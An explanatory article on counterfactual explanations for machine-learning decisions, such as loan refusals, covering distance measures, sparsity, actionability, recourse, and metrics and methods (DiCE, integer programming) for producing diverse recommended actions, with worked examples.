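# Diverse Counterfactual Explanations That Recommend Different Actions

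## Counterfactual explanations and why a person may need several

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their data would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to decide their case the other way. The usual example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagined a bank that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, credits Martens and Provost with a narrower use of the idea in 2013, to find words whose removal would change how a program labels a website. The 2017 paper proposed it more generally for decisions about people, and surveys of the field still start from its formulas.

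The bank's model is a classifier. It takes a record, meaning a list of values for features such as income and debt, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "approve" or "refuse". The applicant's current record, which the model refused, is called the factual. A counterfactual is an altered version of that record which the classifier approves. The bank can state a counterfactual without explaining the model's inner workings, and that was much of the appeal. Even the toy neural network that Wachter and colleagues built for a demonstration has 941 weights, and listing them would not help a customer. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that a counterfactual guarantees approval later only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

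### The search for the nearest approved record

Any working loan model approves a vast number of possible records, and most of them are no use to the applicant. A millionaire with no debts would get the loan. The standard remedy is to look for the approved record that lies closest to the factual. In Russell's notation, with x for the factual, f for the classifier, c for the wanted decision and d for some measure of distance, the problem is:

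minimise d(x, x′) over all records x′, subject to f(x′) = c

Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version of the problem, minimising the sum of d(x, x′) and a penalty, λ(f(x′) − c)², which grows as the model's output moves away from the target. They raised λ step by step until the output came close enough. Because this search can get stuck in a local minimum, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They also remarked that the results of the other runs could serve as alternatives. This works only if the objective has several local minima. Russell observed that for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the objective has a single minimum, so every run ends at the same record.

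### Three distances, and why the choice matters

Which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance d. Three distances are common in this literature. The l0 distance counts the features on which two records differ. The l1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, like the straight-line distance on a map.

Suppose an applicant has an income of £30,000, savings of £2,000 and debts of £8,000, and the bank would approve any of three altered versions of this record.

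| Record | Income | Savings | Debt | l0 | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30 | 2 | 8 | | | |
| A | 36 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 34 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4.1 |
| C | 32 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |

A is nearest by l0, B by l1 and C by l2. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so l2 tends to favor small changes to many features. Which counterfactual is nearest therefore depends on the distance used, and the applicant rarely chooses that distance.

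Units cause further trouble. If the bank records income in pounds and leaves the other two features in thousands, the l1 distances become 6,000 for A, 4,001 for B and 2,004 for C, and the advice switches from B to C although nothing about the applicant has changed. The fix that Wachter and colleagues proposed was to divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get the MAD of income, one takes the median income in the data, works out how far each person's income lies from it, ignoring the sign, and takes the median of those gaps. The distance is then

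d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features. If the MADs are 10 for income, 2 for savings and 4 for debt, record A lies at 0.6, B at 0.65 and C at 1.7, whatever the units.

This scaled l1 distance became a common choice for three reasons. Changes count for less in features that vary a lot between people. A few extreme values barely move a median but can inflate a standard deviation. Minimising l1 also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result is easier to state in a sentence.

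The 2017 paper demonstrates this with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. The search looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With unscaled l2 distance and race restricted to its two codes, one student's grade average had to go from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even these changes added little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviation removed the absurd values. Scaled l1 distance left all five grade averages unchanged and altered only the exam score and, for the two Black students, race.

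The scaled distance fails for a yes-or-no feature on which most people share one answer, because the MAD is zero and the formula divides by it; Russell substituted a multiple of the standard deviation. More fundamentally, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, deny that the spread of values in training data can make features comparable at all. They seem right about effort, since how much incomes vary across a population is poor evidence of how hard this applicant would find it to earn another £6,000. Wachter and colleagues called their distance a first choice, to be refined for the person and the task. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, refine it by measuring a change by how many percentiles of the population it crosses, so the same raise counts as a larger change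 where many people have similar incomes than where few do. Simpler measures remain in use. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, score the size of a change by l1 and the number of changed features by l0.

### What else a counterfactual should satisfy

Distance is one requirement among several. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the wanted decision. It is close, or "proximal", if the total change is small under the chosen distance. It is sparse if it changes few features, which the l0 distance from the factual counts. It is plausible if it looks like a record that a real person might have. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) checks this by measuring the distance to the nearest record in the training data. A counterfactual is actionable if it leaves fixed features such as birthplace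 unchanged and moves one-way features such as age only in the direction they can go.

Papers agree more on the ideas than on what to call them. "Minimality" means sparsity in Guidotti's 2022 survey, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, but in the 2026 fairness paper it means how far the new score is past the threshold. "Feasible" can mean plausible or actionable, depending on the author.

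Plausibility and actionability are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who fails to get a US visa for a conference. A record identical except for birthplace is plausible, since many such students exist and get visas, but the student cannot act on it. A change can also be actionable but implausible, when the steps open to a person would leave them with a combination of features so unusual that the model has hardly seen anything like it.

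The requirements also conflict. In the table above, the sparsest record is not the closest by l1 or l2. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) describes this conflict between sparsity and closeness as common. When Guidotti compared a range of methods, none achieved all the desirable properties at once. Someone has to decide which to give up, usually by setting weights in a formula.

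### Explaining a decision and giving recourse

An applicant turned down by a bank may want to know why, or what to do to be accepted. Karimi and colleagues treat these as separate questions that need separate answers. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and change the next one. A single counterfactual can work well for understanding and contesting a decision but fail to help the person change the next one.

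Their own law students show how. For one of the Black students, the computed explanation was that the prediction would have been average with an LSAT score of 33.5 and a different race. As an explanation this is valuable, because it reveals that the prediction depends on race and gives the student grounds for complaint. As advice it is worthless. (The inference runs one way only. A counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race played no part.)

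The student lacks recourse, which Ustun and colleagues define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. They stress that explaining a model or making it transparent does not provide recourse. Even when anyone can read a linear model, some people may have no way to get approved, because the model relies on features they cannot change or because the bank has set a very high threshold. A failed search proves that no way exists only if the search was exhaustive. For linear classifiers, Ustun and colleagues' method either returns the easiest actionable change that would alter the decision or certifies that no change it allows would do so.

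Legal rules have mostly dealt with explaining decisions. US credit rules require lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and Barocas and colleagues note that a lender may give only "length of residence", without saying whether the residence was too short or how much longer would be enough. They see such notices as justifications owed to the applicant as a matter of fair procedure, whereas counterfactuals are meant to guide what the applicant does next.

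European law has moved closer to counterfactuals. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues could write that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case that changed this. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court found a genuine right to an explanation. It ruled that providing a complex formula would not satisfy this right, but suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. But the court said the right was mainly meant to let people contest decisions, and an explanation that named the customer's age could serve that purpose without identifying anything she could change.

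### Why offer more than one

Wachter and colleagues first proposed offering people several diverse counterfactuals because a single one may rest on data that is "both correct and unable to be altered by the data subject", even when the person could change other data. For example, the nearest approved record might differ from an applicant's in age, while a slightly more distant one differs in debt. An applicant shown only the nearest record would conclude that the case is hopeless.

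A method can rule out changes to features specified as fixed, and many methods now do. It is harder to determine which of the remaining changes suits a particular applicant. Laugel and colleagues argue for offering several explanations because people's needs are mostly unstated and differ from one person to the next. Each person can then discard the options that do not fit. Ustun and colleagues sketch such a list for a hypothetical borrower who has been refused a loan. She could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The bank has no formula for determining which of these is easiest for her. Russell notes that when a search finds no other option, learning that none exists is also useful to the person.

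Barocas and colleagues warn that each additional counterfactual reveals a little more of the model, so a lender worried about its trade secrets may refuse to provide several. They also warn that a lender that discloses only some of the possible changes decides for the applicant which ones are worth hearing about, and may choose with its own interests in mind.

However, more counterfactuals don't help if they all recommend nearly the same change. Guidotti compares two sets of three valid counterfactuals. In the first, a customer would be approved with a yearly income of $15,000, $15,100 or $14,800. In the second, the customer could gain approval by earning $15,000, owning a car, or paying off other debts first. Only the second set gives the customer different actions to choose from.

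### How to read a decision tree

Some methods get their alternatives from decision trees, a kind of classifier that sorts records through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. A record starts at the first test, the root, and follows a branch based on each result until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which gives the decision. Training on past cases determines the tests and their thresholds.

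Suppose a second bank uses a small tree. It first asks whether income is at least 36 (again in thousands of pounds). If so, it asks whether debt is at most 10. If not, it asks about savings and then, for those who have enough, about debt. The tree has five leaves:

| Leaf | Answers on the path from the root | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income at least 36; debt at most 10 | Approve |
| 2 | Income at least 36; debt above 10 | Refuse |
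| 3 | Income below 36; savings at least 4; debt at most 6 | Approve |
| 4 | Income below 36; savings at least 4; debt above 6 | Refuse |
| 5 | Income below 36; savings below 4 | Refuse |

Every record falls into exactly one leaf, and all records in a leaf get the same decision, so this bank treats incomes of 37 and 90 alike if the debts are small. A feature can appear in more than one question with different thresholds, so a debt of 8 is acceptable on the high-income branch but too much on the other.

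The applicant from the earlier table, with income 30, savings 2 and debt 8, ends in leaf 5. Leaves 1 and 3 are favourable. To find the nearest record in a favourable leaf, we follow the path from the root to that leaf, move each feature that breaks a condition just far enough to meet it, and leave the rest unchanged. Doing this for every favourable leaf and keeping the record with the smallest total change solves the search problem exactly. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 recourse methods, places methods that use such root-to-leaf paths alongside those that use formal solvers.

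To reach leaf 1, this applicant needs only 6 more in income, since a debt of 8 already passes. To reach leaf 3, the applicant needs 2 more in savings and 2 less in debt, with no change in income. The first change is smaller under the l0 norm, but the second is smaller under l1 and l2.

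## What makes two recommended actions different

In the small tree above, the applicant could reach one favourable leaf by earning more and the other by saving more and owing less. These actions are clearly different, but other pairs are harder to judge. A bank might advise an applicant to repay the loan over a shorter period or a longer one, to earn £31,000 or £51,000, or to earn £31,000 with or without saving an extra £1,000. Whether each pair contains one recommendation or two depends on what counts as a difference.

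### Three kinds of diversity

Laugel and colleagues reviewed 33 methods that return several counterfactuals, and found three notions of diversity behind them.

Counterfactuals are diverse in criteria when they balance qualities such as closeness and sparsity differently. For example, one might change a single feature by a lot, while another might change three features by a little. Some methods that seek this kind of diversity look for the Pareto front, the set of counterfactuals that can't be improved on in one quality without doing worse in another.

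A set of counterfactuals is diverse in feature values when the records in it are far apart. A method may divide the possible records into regions, such as age groups, and take one counterfactual from each, or it may reward distance between counterfactuals during the search.

Diversity in actions means the person would have to do different things. Laugel and colleagues mention three ways to achieve it: using counterfactuals with a large l0 distance from one another, counterfactuals from different leaves of a decision tree, or counterfactuals that move the same feature in opposite directions.

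In one classification, 23 methods are designed to vary only feature values, six to vary actions, three to vary criteria, and one to vary both criteria and feature values. So most methods for "diverse" counterfactuals are not designed to vary the advice.

The review does not clearly separate feature values from actions, though. It links a large l0 distance between counterfactuals to both, and it uses Russell's method as an example of both. It classifies CADEX under feature values, although CADEX bars each new counterfactual from using the features that earlier ones used, which looks like a direct way of getting different actions. The classification is a good guide to what designers intended, but it does not provide a test for whether two counterfactuals recommend different actions. Such a test has to start from a definition of an action.

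### One applicant and five ways to approval

A third bank will serve as the example from here on. It looks at income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and at the term of the loan in months. The applicant has an income of 20, wants to repay over 24 months, and has savings of 1. The bank's decision tree leads to a refusal only if income is at most 30, the term is above 12 and at most 36, and savings are at most 5. The applicant meets all of these conditions. The other five leaves are favourable:

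| Leaf | Conditions | Nearest whole-number counterfactual | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income at most 30; term at most 12 | Term 12 | Shorten the loan by 12 months |
| B | Income at most 30; term above 12 and at most 36; savings above 5 | Savings 6 | Save 5 more |
| C | Income at most 30; term above 36 | Term 37 | Lengthen the loan by 13 months |
| D | Income above 30 and at most 50 | Income 31 | Earn 11 more |
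| E | Income above 50 | Income 51 | Earn 31 more |

Both shorter and longer loans pass, a pattern a bank could easily find in its records if short loans leave little time for things to go wrong and long ones have low monthly payments. Leaves D and E are separate because the tree predicts a lower risk of default in E, but both risks are low enough for approval.

The refused records form a single box, with limits on income, term and savings. Crossing any one of these limits is enough to avoid refusal, so this applicant never needs to change more than one feature.

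### What an action consists of

Ustun and colleagues define an action as a list of changes, one for each feature, that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one when added to the person's record. In the earlier notation, an action is a vector a for which f(x + a) is the wanted decision. To get the action from a counterfactual x′, one subtracts: a = x′ − x. With the features in the order income, term, savings, the five actions are:

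- A: (0, −12, 0)
- B: (0, 0, +5)
- C: (0, +13, 0)
- D: (+11, 0, 0)
- E: (+31, 0, 0)

Some software already displays counterfactuals in this form. The R package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) can print the change in each numeric feature as a signed amount, with a blank marker for features that don't change.

Three things can be read off an action. The feature set is the list of features with a non-zero entry. The direction pattern adds whether each of those entries is positive or negative. The amounts are the numbers themselves. Each gives a finer description than the one before, so two actions can differ in three grades:

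1. They have different feature sets. A changes the term and B changes savings.
2. They have the same feature set but different direction patterns. A shortens the loan and C lengthens it.
3. They have the same direction pattern and differ only in amount. D and E both raise income.

With three numeric features, there are 7 possible feature sets and 26 possible direction patterns, because each feature can go up, go down or stay the same, and leaving all three unchanged is not an action.

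Most authors consider two actions different when they change different sets of features. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024), for example, calls for counterfactuals "changing different features so that distinct actions can be taken". By that standard A and C are not distinct actions, which seems wrong, because an applicant who can't afford higher monthly payments has no use for A but might gladly accept C.

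A difference in amount alone usually looks empty, and between D and E it is. Anyone who manages to earn 51 has already passed 31 on the way, and the bank would have approved them there. (E could still matter if the bank charged less interest at lower risk, but then the person would be choosing between two outcomes and not between two ways to the same one.)

Amounts matter more when an action changes several features. Suppose another lender ignores the term and approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 40. The same applicant scores 22 and needs 18 more. They could raise income by 16 and savings by 1, or income by 2 and savings by 8. Both actions have the same direction pattern, but the first suits someone who has been offered a better job and the second suits someone who expects a small inheritance. Unlike with D and E, neither action requires less than the other on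 every feature. A rule that ignores all differences in amount would treat these two actions as the same, so the applicant would lose a real choice.

### Needless changes

None of these comparisons can be trusted if the counterfactuals contain changes that do no work. A needless change is a changed feature that could go back to its old value without costing the person the favourable decision. Take three approved records:

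| Record | Income | Term | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 31 | 24 | 1 |
| D₁ | 31 | 24 | 2 |
| D₂ | 31 | 23 | 1 |

The counterfactuals change three different sets of features: income alone, income and savings, and income and loan term. All three contain the same advice, to earn 11 more, because the extra £1,000 of savings and the month off the loan don't affect the decision. An applicant who reads the list as three options has been misled, and might try to save money that the bank never required.

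Russell calls this "gratuitous diversity" and reports a case where the search avoided it. One of the law students needed only a higher entrance-exam score, 36.4 instead of 18.3, and the search offered no further versions that also changed the student's earlier grades. It did less well on credit data. Towards the end of its long lists, successive counterfactuals repeated a group of large changes while "incidental variables" switched in and out. Russell suggests stopping the list earlier or searching less greedily.

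Two papers check for unnecessary changes, but their checks are not equivalent. *MCCE* (2021) measures redundancy as the number of features that can each be changed back without changing the predicted class. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) requires a counterfactual to be irreducible, so that no smaller subset of its changes would alter the decision. For example, a model might refuse anyone whose home and job are in different towns. Suppose a counterfactual recommends paying off the applicant's debt, which is sufficient by itself, and also moving both home and job to another town. Undoing only one of the moves would put home and job in different towns and lead to a refusal, so a feature-by-feature check finds no unnecessary changes. But the applicant would still be approved if both moves were undone. Only the second check detects this, and the number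 of subsets it must consider doubles with each additional changed feature.

The feature-by-feature count of superfluous changes can also be too high. The third bank approves a record with income 31 and savings 6, and would still approve it if either change were undone, but not both. The count is therefore two, although only one change is superfluous. The record combines the changes in D and B, and a clean-up will reduce it to one or the other depending on which feature it tries first.

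Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, a widely used method that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and then removes some of the unnecessary changes. After the search, DiCE restores numeric features to their original values one at a time, as long as the new decision holds. It only tries this for changes below a threshold that depends on how much the feature varies in the data, and it leaves categorical features such as occupation alone, so large unnecessary changes can survive. Even so, after this step the counterfactuals changed fewer features on all four datasets tested. They also differed from one another on a smaller share of features, which means that part of the measured diversity had come from unnecessary changes.

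*MCCE* points out that the check for needless changes ignores dependence between features. If someone takes a better-paid job, their job title and income will both change. Calling one of these changes redundant because the model uses only the other would be misleading, since the person taking the job can't avoid either.

E changes only income, raising it from 20 to 51. Resetting income to 20 would lose the approval, so E contains no needless change under the definition. But 20 of the 31 added are surplus. Detecting that surplus requires comparing amounts, which the definition leaves out because it only checks whether each feature has to change.

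### Two uses of the l0 distance

This literature uses the l0 distance in two ways that are easy to confuse. The distance from the factual to a counterfactual measures sparsity, as before, and designers want it to be low. They want a high l0 distance between two counterfactuals, which is the number of features on which the two suggestions differ.

Mothilal and colleagues made a score out of each. With k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ and d features, their sparsity score is

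sparsity = 1 − [ Σᵢ l0(x, cᵢ) ] / (k · d)

and their count-diversity is

count-diversity = [ Σ l0(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs i < j ] / [ d · k(k − 1)/2 ]

The first is the average share of features that stay the same, and the second is the average share of features on which two counterfactuals differ. Both are still in use. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) presents both as metrics for medical systems and adds that people find the number of changed features easier to understand than the sparsity score.

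In the loan example, every counterfactual changes one of the three features, so the sparsity score is 0.67. Count-diversity compares the counterfactuals in pairs. A and C differ only in term, and D and E differ only in income, so each of these pairs scores 0.33. A has a term of 12 and savings of 1, while B has a term of 24 and savings of 6, so they differ on two features and score 0.67. Of the ten pairs among the five counterfactuals, eight differ on two features and two differ on one, so the whole set scores 18/30, or 0.60.

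The l0 distance gives "shorten the loan or lengthen it" the same score as "earn more or earn much more" because it only records whether two values differ. It does not use the applicant's current value, which is needed to tell whether the two values lie on the same side of it or on opposite sides. For example, terms of 12 and 37 months are opposite recommendations for someone who asked for 24 months, but both mean a shorter loan for someone who asked for 60.

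Distances that take size into account do not solve this problem. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation evaluation, finds that researchers usually measure diversity by the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals, or by the number of pairs further apart than some threshold. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) builds the threshold into the search by requiring each new counterfactual to lie at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones. In the loan example, the terms of A and C are 25 apart and the incomes of D and E are 20 apart. If the typical spread in the data is 10 for both features, the scaled distances are 2.5 and 2.0. If the spread of incomes is 5 instead, D and E are 4.0 apart and become the more diverse pair. Any threshold below 2.0 accepts both pairs in either case.

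The two roles of l0 also constrain each other. Two counterfactuals can differ only on features that at least one of them changed, so l0(cᵢ, cⱼ) is never more than l0(x, cᵢ) + l0(x, cⱼ), and count-diversity can't exceed twice the average number of changed features divided by d. When every action changes a single feature, the maximum is 0.67 with three features and 0.10 with twenty, so scores from datasets with different numbers of features are not comparable. A set of twenty excellent one-step suggestions, each about a different feature, would score 0.10, and a method could easily beat it by altering six or seven features in every counterfactual. Unnecessary changes can also raise the score. The records D, D₁ and D₂ have a count-diversity of 4/9, or 0.44, which is higher than the 0.33 of A and C, although they amount to one suggestion and A and C to two.

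### Counting feature sets and direction patterns

An alternative is to count kinds of action directly. Sabu and colleagues count the distinct sets of changed features among the returned counterfactuals. They call this number k_eff and describe it as the number of distinct intervention strategies. The five loan counterfactuals have three distinct feature sets (term, savings and income) but four distinct direction patterns, because the term goes down in A and up in C.

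The measures can give different results for the same pair. The last row below uses the lender that adds income to twice the savings and ignores the term, which stays in the record.

| Pair | Count-diversity | Distinct feature sets | Distinct direction patterns | Real choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: shorter loan, or more savings | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A and C: shorter loan, or longer loan | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
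| D and E: earn 31, or earn 51 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | No |
| D and D₁: earn 31, with or without extra savings | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Mostly more income, or mostly more savings | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Counting feature sets misses the choice between A and C and wrongly counts D and D₁ as a choice. Counting direction patterns corrects only the first mistake. Removing needless changes first turns D₁ into D, and direction patterns then give the right answer in every row except the last, where the trade-off is entirely in the amounts. Count-diversity gives that last pair a high score of 0.67, but it would give the same score to two actions that both raise income and savings, with one raising each by more, so the score doesn't show that there is a trade-off.

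The disagreement also appears in real data. Sabu and colleagues tested a method on a German credit dataset, and its ten counterfactuals per applicant had a count-diversity of only 0.12 but used 7.72 different feature sets on average.

Counting distinct feature sets has two weaknesses. The count can't exceed the number of counterfactuals, so a method that returns ten has an advantage over one that returns three. It also ignores how much the sets differ. "Change your savings, debt, term and income" and "change your savings, debt and term" count as two strategies, just as "change your savings" and "change your term" do. Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, distinguishes these cases. It is 3/4 for the first pair and 0 for the second. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (Bensalem,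 Djelil and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare the features that two search methods changed for the same cases, but it would work equally well within one list of suggestions.

Another possibility is to compare the actions as vectors. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), which deals with images, computes diversity from the differences between the original and each of two counterfactuals. Subtracting one action from the other cancels out the factual, so l0, l1 and l2 give the same result for the actions as for the counterfactual records. The angle between the actions captures a distinction that l0 misses. Its cosine is −1 for A and C, which point in opposite directions, +1 for D and E, which point the same way, and 0 for A and B, which share no feature. But the angle depends on units when two actions share several features. For the two actions that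 mix income and savings, the cosine is 0.30 with savings in thousands of pounds and 0.55 with savings in hundreds.

### Categories and special codes

The values of a feature such as the purpose of a loan can't be subtracted, so an action has to record the old and new values instead of an amount. The R package also does this, by printing the new category. DiCE assigns a distance of 1 if two categories differ and 0 if they do not. Mothilal and colleagues decided against basing the distance on how common each category is because frequency, like the spread of incomes, is a poor guide to the effort a change requires.

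The direction pattern records "up" or "down" only for numbers, so it can miss differences between changes to a category. Suppose the bank would approve the applicant if the loan were for a car or for a training course instead of a holiday. Both counterfactuals change the purpose and neither has a direction, so they share a feature set and a direction pattern, even though they are quite different plans for the applicant. For unordered categories, the sensible fix is to treat each new value as its own pattern. Ordered categories behave more like numbers. Going from a high-school education to either a master's degree or a doctorate is a step up, and the two changes differ in amount.

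An example that Mothilal and colleagues print shows how much this matters. The data come from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The factual is a single woman of 22 with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE returned four counterfactuals:

| | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Master's degree; age 65; married; male |
| 2 | Doctorate; self-employed; age 34 |
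| 3 | 33 hours a week; white-collar job; age 47; married |
| 4 | 57 hours a week; professional school; married |

The records have eight features, so the six pairs of counterfactuals could differ in 48 places. They differ in 29, a count-diversity of 0.60. Six of the 29 differences are in age, which she can change only by waiting, and three are in sex. Another six are in education, but half of those are between two advanced degrees. Each of the four counterfactuals changes a different set of features, but three of them recommend a further degree.

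The third and fourth records also may only appear to contradict each other about working hours. If the model would still predict a high income for the third record with her hours left at 45, the cut to 33 is needless, and removing it removes the contradiction. Removing needless changes matters at least as much for direction patterns as for feature sets, since a needless change can create a false opposition as easily as it can add an extra feature.

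Some features mix numbers with codes, and then even the sign of a change can mislead. Russell used home-loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which one feature gives the months since a person last fell behind on payments. The value −7 is a code, used for instance when the person has never fallen behind. For one applicant with a value of 3, the first counterfactual had −7 and a later one had 83. Both describe someone with a cleaner payment history, but subtraction gives −10 and +80, which look like changes in opposite directions. The sign is meaningful only when the old and new values are both real quantities, so a move to or from a code has to count as a change of category.

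### Differences too small to matter

All the counts so far depend on whether two values are equal, so incomes of 31 and 31.01 count as different. Two counterfactuals with those incomes have the same l0 distance between them as A and C. Rounding to the nearest thousand before comparing would fix most such cases, but it would still separate 31.49 from 31.51.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a more careful test, which counts a difference as perceptible only if it changes the words a person would use to describe the feature. They divide each numeric feature into a few named ranges with blurred borders, such as "low", "medium" and "high". A counterfactual's perceptibility score is the share of its changed features that pass the test. They ran DiCE on a model that predicts flight delays from 13 features, and asked for five counterfactuals per flight. Only 30.8% of the counterfactuals were fully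 perceptible. In another 69.1%, some of the changes were too small to alter the description. The researchers chose a "common-sense" vocabulary instead of collecting one from passengers, so these figures depend on where they drew the borders. They also assumed that any change of category is perceptible, which they acknowledge is simplistic.

The test is better suited to comparing two counterfactuals than to comparing a counterfactual with the factual. Suppose the loan applicant earned 30 instead of 20. A rise to 31 would then secure the loan, though most people would describe both incomes in the same words. Discarding that change because it is small would remove useful advice. Bensalem and colleagues call partly perceptible counterfactuals potentially deceptive, because a person may overlook a change that the decision depends on. If the bank already approves two counterfactuals with incomes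 of 31 and 31.01, the difference doesn't affect the decision, and merging them loses no option. It therefore makes sense to test each change against the model first, and to ignore small differences only when comparing the actions that remain.

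## Methods that recommend changing different features

If two actions count as different when they change different features, an obvious way to collect several is to find the easiest action, forbid the set of features it changes, and search again. Other methods don't consider which features change. Some favor counterfactuals that are far apart, while others sample thousands of approved records and return a few typical ones. These methods may recommend changes to different features, but they don't have to.

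### Forbidding a feature set and solving again

For linear classifiers, Ustun and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each feature the person can act on, the program lists the permitted changes, such as giving up one credit card or two. A variable, uⱼ, is 1 if feature j keeps its old value and 0 if it changes. The solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score to the threshold, using at most one change per feature. In their credit experiments, this search took less than a tenth of a second.

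Let S be the set of features that the cheapest action changes, and d the number of features. Before the next search, the program gains one constraint:

Σ uⱼ (over features not in S) + Σ (1 − uⱼ) (over features in S) ≤ d − 1

The left side counts the features that the new and old actions both change or both leave alone. An action that changes the same set of features as the old one would match it on all d features, so the constraint rules it out. Actions that change any other set stay available. The search repeats until the list is long enough or no action remains. If none remains, the list contains the lowest-cost action for every feature set that can work. Ustun and colleagues suggest using the length of that complete list to measure how flexible a person's recourse is.

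A list of ten made this way has ten distinct feature sets, but some of its changes may be unnecessary. For example, the lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 40, and the applicant has an income of 20 and savings of 1. Suppose changes come in whole thousands, and the lender rates adding a thousand to income as twice as hard as adding a thousand to savings.

| Search | Cheapest action still allowed | Cost |
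|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save 9 more | 9 |
| 2 | Save 9 more and earn 1 more | 11 |
| 3 | Earn 18 more | 36 |

In the second search, saving only 8 more would require earning 2 more, at a cost of 12. Repeating the first action and adding a pay rise that has no effect has a lower cost, so the applicant gets three feature sets that amount to only two different suggestions.

A stricter constraint, Σ uⱼ ≥ 1 over the features in S, would prevent this. It forces each new action to leave at least one feature in S unchanged, so it also removes every action that changes all of S plus other features. Some of the actions it removes are good options, as one of Ustun and colleagues' lists shows. They trained a model with 16 features on the payment records of 30,000 credit-card customers and produced five actions for a person it had refused. Months in the list are counts out of the last six.

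| | Most recent payment | Months with zero balance | Months with low spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | $0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | $790 | | |
| 2 | $515 | 2 | |
| 3 | | 4 | |
| 4 | $775 | | 5 |
| 5 | $500 | 2 | 5 |

Each of the five actions changes a different set of features, but all the sets are drawn from the same three features. One month less of low spending replaces only $15 of the payment, so actions 4 and 5 are nearly the same as actions 1 and 2, respectively. The stricter constraint would leave only actions 1 and 3. This would remove the near-repeats, but it would also remove action 2, which saves the person $275 in exchange for one more month with a zero balance and might well be the easiest of the five.

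Both constraints allow at most one action for each set of features. With a linear classifier, this never excludes a useful change in the opposite direction, because raising a feature always moves the score the same way and the program omits changes that would move it the wrong way. It does exclude actions that change the same features by different amounts, so only the mixture of income and savings that minimizes the cost function can appear. With the decision tree from the loan example, the same rule would also exclude the longer loan once the search had found the shorter one. Ustun and colleagues suggest extending their method to non-linear models by fitting a linear model around the person's record, but a failed search would then no longer prove that the person has no recourse.

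### Rewarding distance between counterfactuals

DiCE handles models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with their input. Mothilal and colleagues search for all k counterfactuals at once, by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises records that the model refuses. The second penalises distance from the factual. The third rewards diversity, and the published weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. K is a square matrix of similarities, with entries

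Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

An entry is 1 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), condenses the matrix into one number, which is zero if any two rows are the same. Mothilal and colleagues borrowed it from determinantal point processes, a tool for choosing varied subsets. With two counterfactuals at distance r, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 1/(1 + r) in the other two places, so

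det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + r)²

Identical counterfactuals score 0. The score rises with distance but never reaches 1. It is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 at distance 1, 1 − 1/9 = 0.889 at distance 2, and 0.992 at distance 10.

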